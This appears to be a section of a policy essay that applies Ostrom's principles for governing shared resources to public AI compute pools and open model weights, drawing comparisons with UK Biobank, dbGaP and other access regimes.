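Many communities have managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation for centuries by setting rules for their use. The Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the full value of an extra cow while all the herders share the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules.

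Ostrom identified eight principles that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to have in common. Compute resembles a shared pasture because one user's job leaves less for others. Model weights don't get used up, although somebody still has to maintain and document the model.

| Ostrom's principle | Public compute pool | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on what people share and who may use it | Yes | Lost on publication |
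| What people take matches local conditions and what they contribute | In part: users mostly contribute reports | No: anyone can take without contributing |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Weak: officials set most rules | Only among the people who make the model |
| Monitoring by people accountable to users | Good for quantity, weak for content | People can study the model, but not monitor its users |
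| Penalties that rise with the offence | Possible | Only for uploaders and hosts |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible through appeals | Only on platforms |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | Depends on the law behind the pool | Yes, for foundations and volunteer groups |
| Larger systems work in layers | Yes, in EuroHPC | Weak: no authority covers every copy |

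*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to five layers of AI: data, compute, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. It rates each of the 40 combinations from undeveloped to mature. Public compute rates well on monitoring but badly on users' say over the rules. In the US pool, for example, administrators decide who is eligible. Penalties that rise with the offence are among the least developed parts of the scheme. The ratings are one scholar's judgement of the literature, and Garrido-Merchán does not present them as measurements.

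### Penalties and votes

The low rating for penalties usefully corrects the idea that compute pools are already good at them. An operator can escalate gradually, but so could UK Biobank, and it let hundreds of institutions go without confirming deletion. After the breach, it banned whole hospitals and closed the platform to everyone. One of the hospitals was banned even though the dataset it had obtained from the seller came from someone else's project, and UK Biobank said it might reconsider the decision. The reopened platform has a sensible intermediate step, which is to give access only to researchers and institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and deletion.

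A compute pool could publish a scale of penalties in advance. It might withhold new grants over a late report, pause a project over unapproved work, and suspend users for several months if they lend their accounts. It would ban users who deliberately cause harm and report them to the police. Platforms can apply a similar scale to people who upload models, but not to people who have already downloaded them.

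Giving users a say transfers only for some decisions. Herders who overgraze their own pasture suffer for it, so they have a reason to make good rules and enforce them. Users of a compute pool likewise suffer from long queues and wasted grants, so they should help decide how to ration chips. When a user trains a model to attack hospitals, however, the harm is to strangers. Stricter checks would burden users and bring them little benefit, so users should not set safety rules alone. UK Biobank refers some applications to a panel of participants, the people whose data is at stake. A pool could similarly put members of the public and hospital security staff on the committee that reviews dangerous projects.

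### Openness without shared control

Garrido-Merchán, drawing on work by Widder and colleagues, describes "openwashing", in which a company publishes weights but keeps the training data secret and relies on computing power that nobody else can afford. Outsiders can use the model but have no say in how the company makes the next one. By this standard, open weights alone are not a commons. BLOOM comes closer because its researchers built and documented it together. A commons can also restrict access. Some Indigenous groups, for instance, claim the right to decide collectively who may use data about them.

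The complaint is fair, and it gives public bodies a good reason to ask for data and documentation as well as weights. A group that shares control over making a model may make a better decision about whether to publish it if the group governs itself well. But once the model is published, the group has no more power over other people's copies than a company would.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Feature it requires | Fit with compute pools | Fit with open weights |
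|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard with several providers (UPI) | Providers that someone can suspend | Good, but untried on a large scale | Hosted services only |
| Limits on each transaction (UPI) | Harm that grows with size | Good for rationing, poor for safety | None |
| Reasons, appeals and remedies (UN safeguards) | An operator that makes decisions about people | Good | Only for services built on a model |
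| Committee review (dbGaP) | Power to refuse access | Good for sensitive projects | Good before publication, useless afterwards |
| Secure room with output checks (UK Biobank) | Revocable access and a guarded exit | Good, if models are tested before they leave | Hosted models only |
| Downloads for approved users (dbGaP, UK Biobank until 2024) | Recipients who protect and delete their copies | Poor for sensitive models and data | Poor where one leak would be dangerous |
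| Digital public goods standard | Someone to check the documents | Good for the pool's software | Good for documentation, poor for misuse |
| Shared vulnerability reporting | Users who want the fix | Good | Good for honest users, no help against misuse |
| Steward duties (Cyber Resilience Act) | An identifiable maintainer | Too light for an operator | Good for organisations, poor for anonymous adapters |
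| Rising penalties (Ostrom) | Revocable access | Good, but little developed | Uploaders and hosts only |
| Users' say over the rules (Ostrom) | Users who bear the cost of bad rules | Good for rationing, poor for safety | Only before publication |
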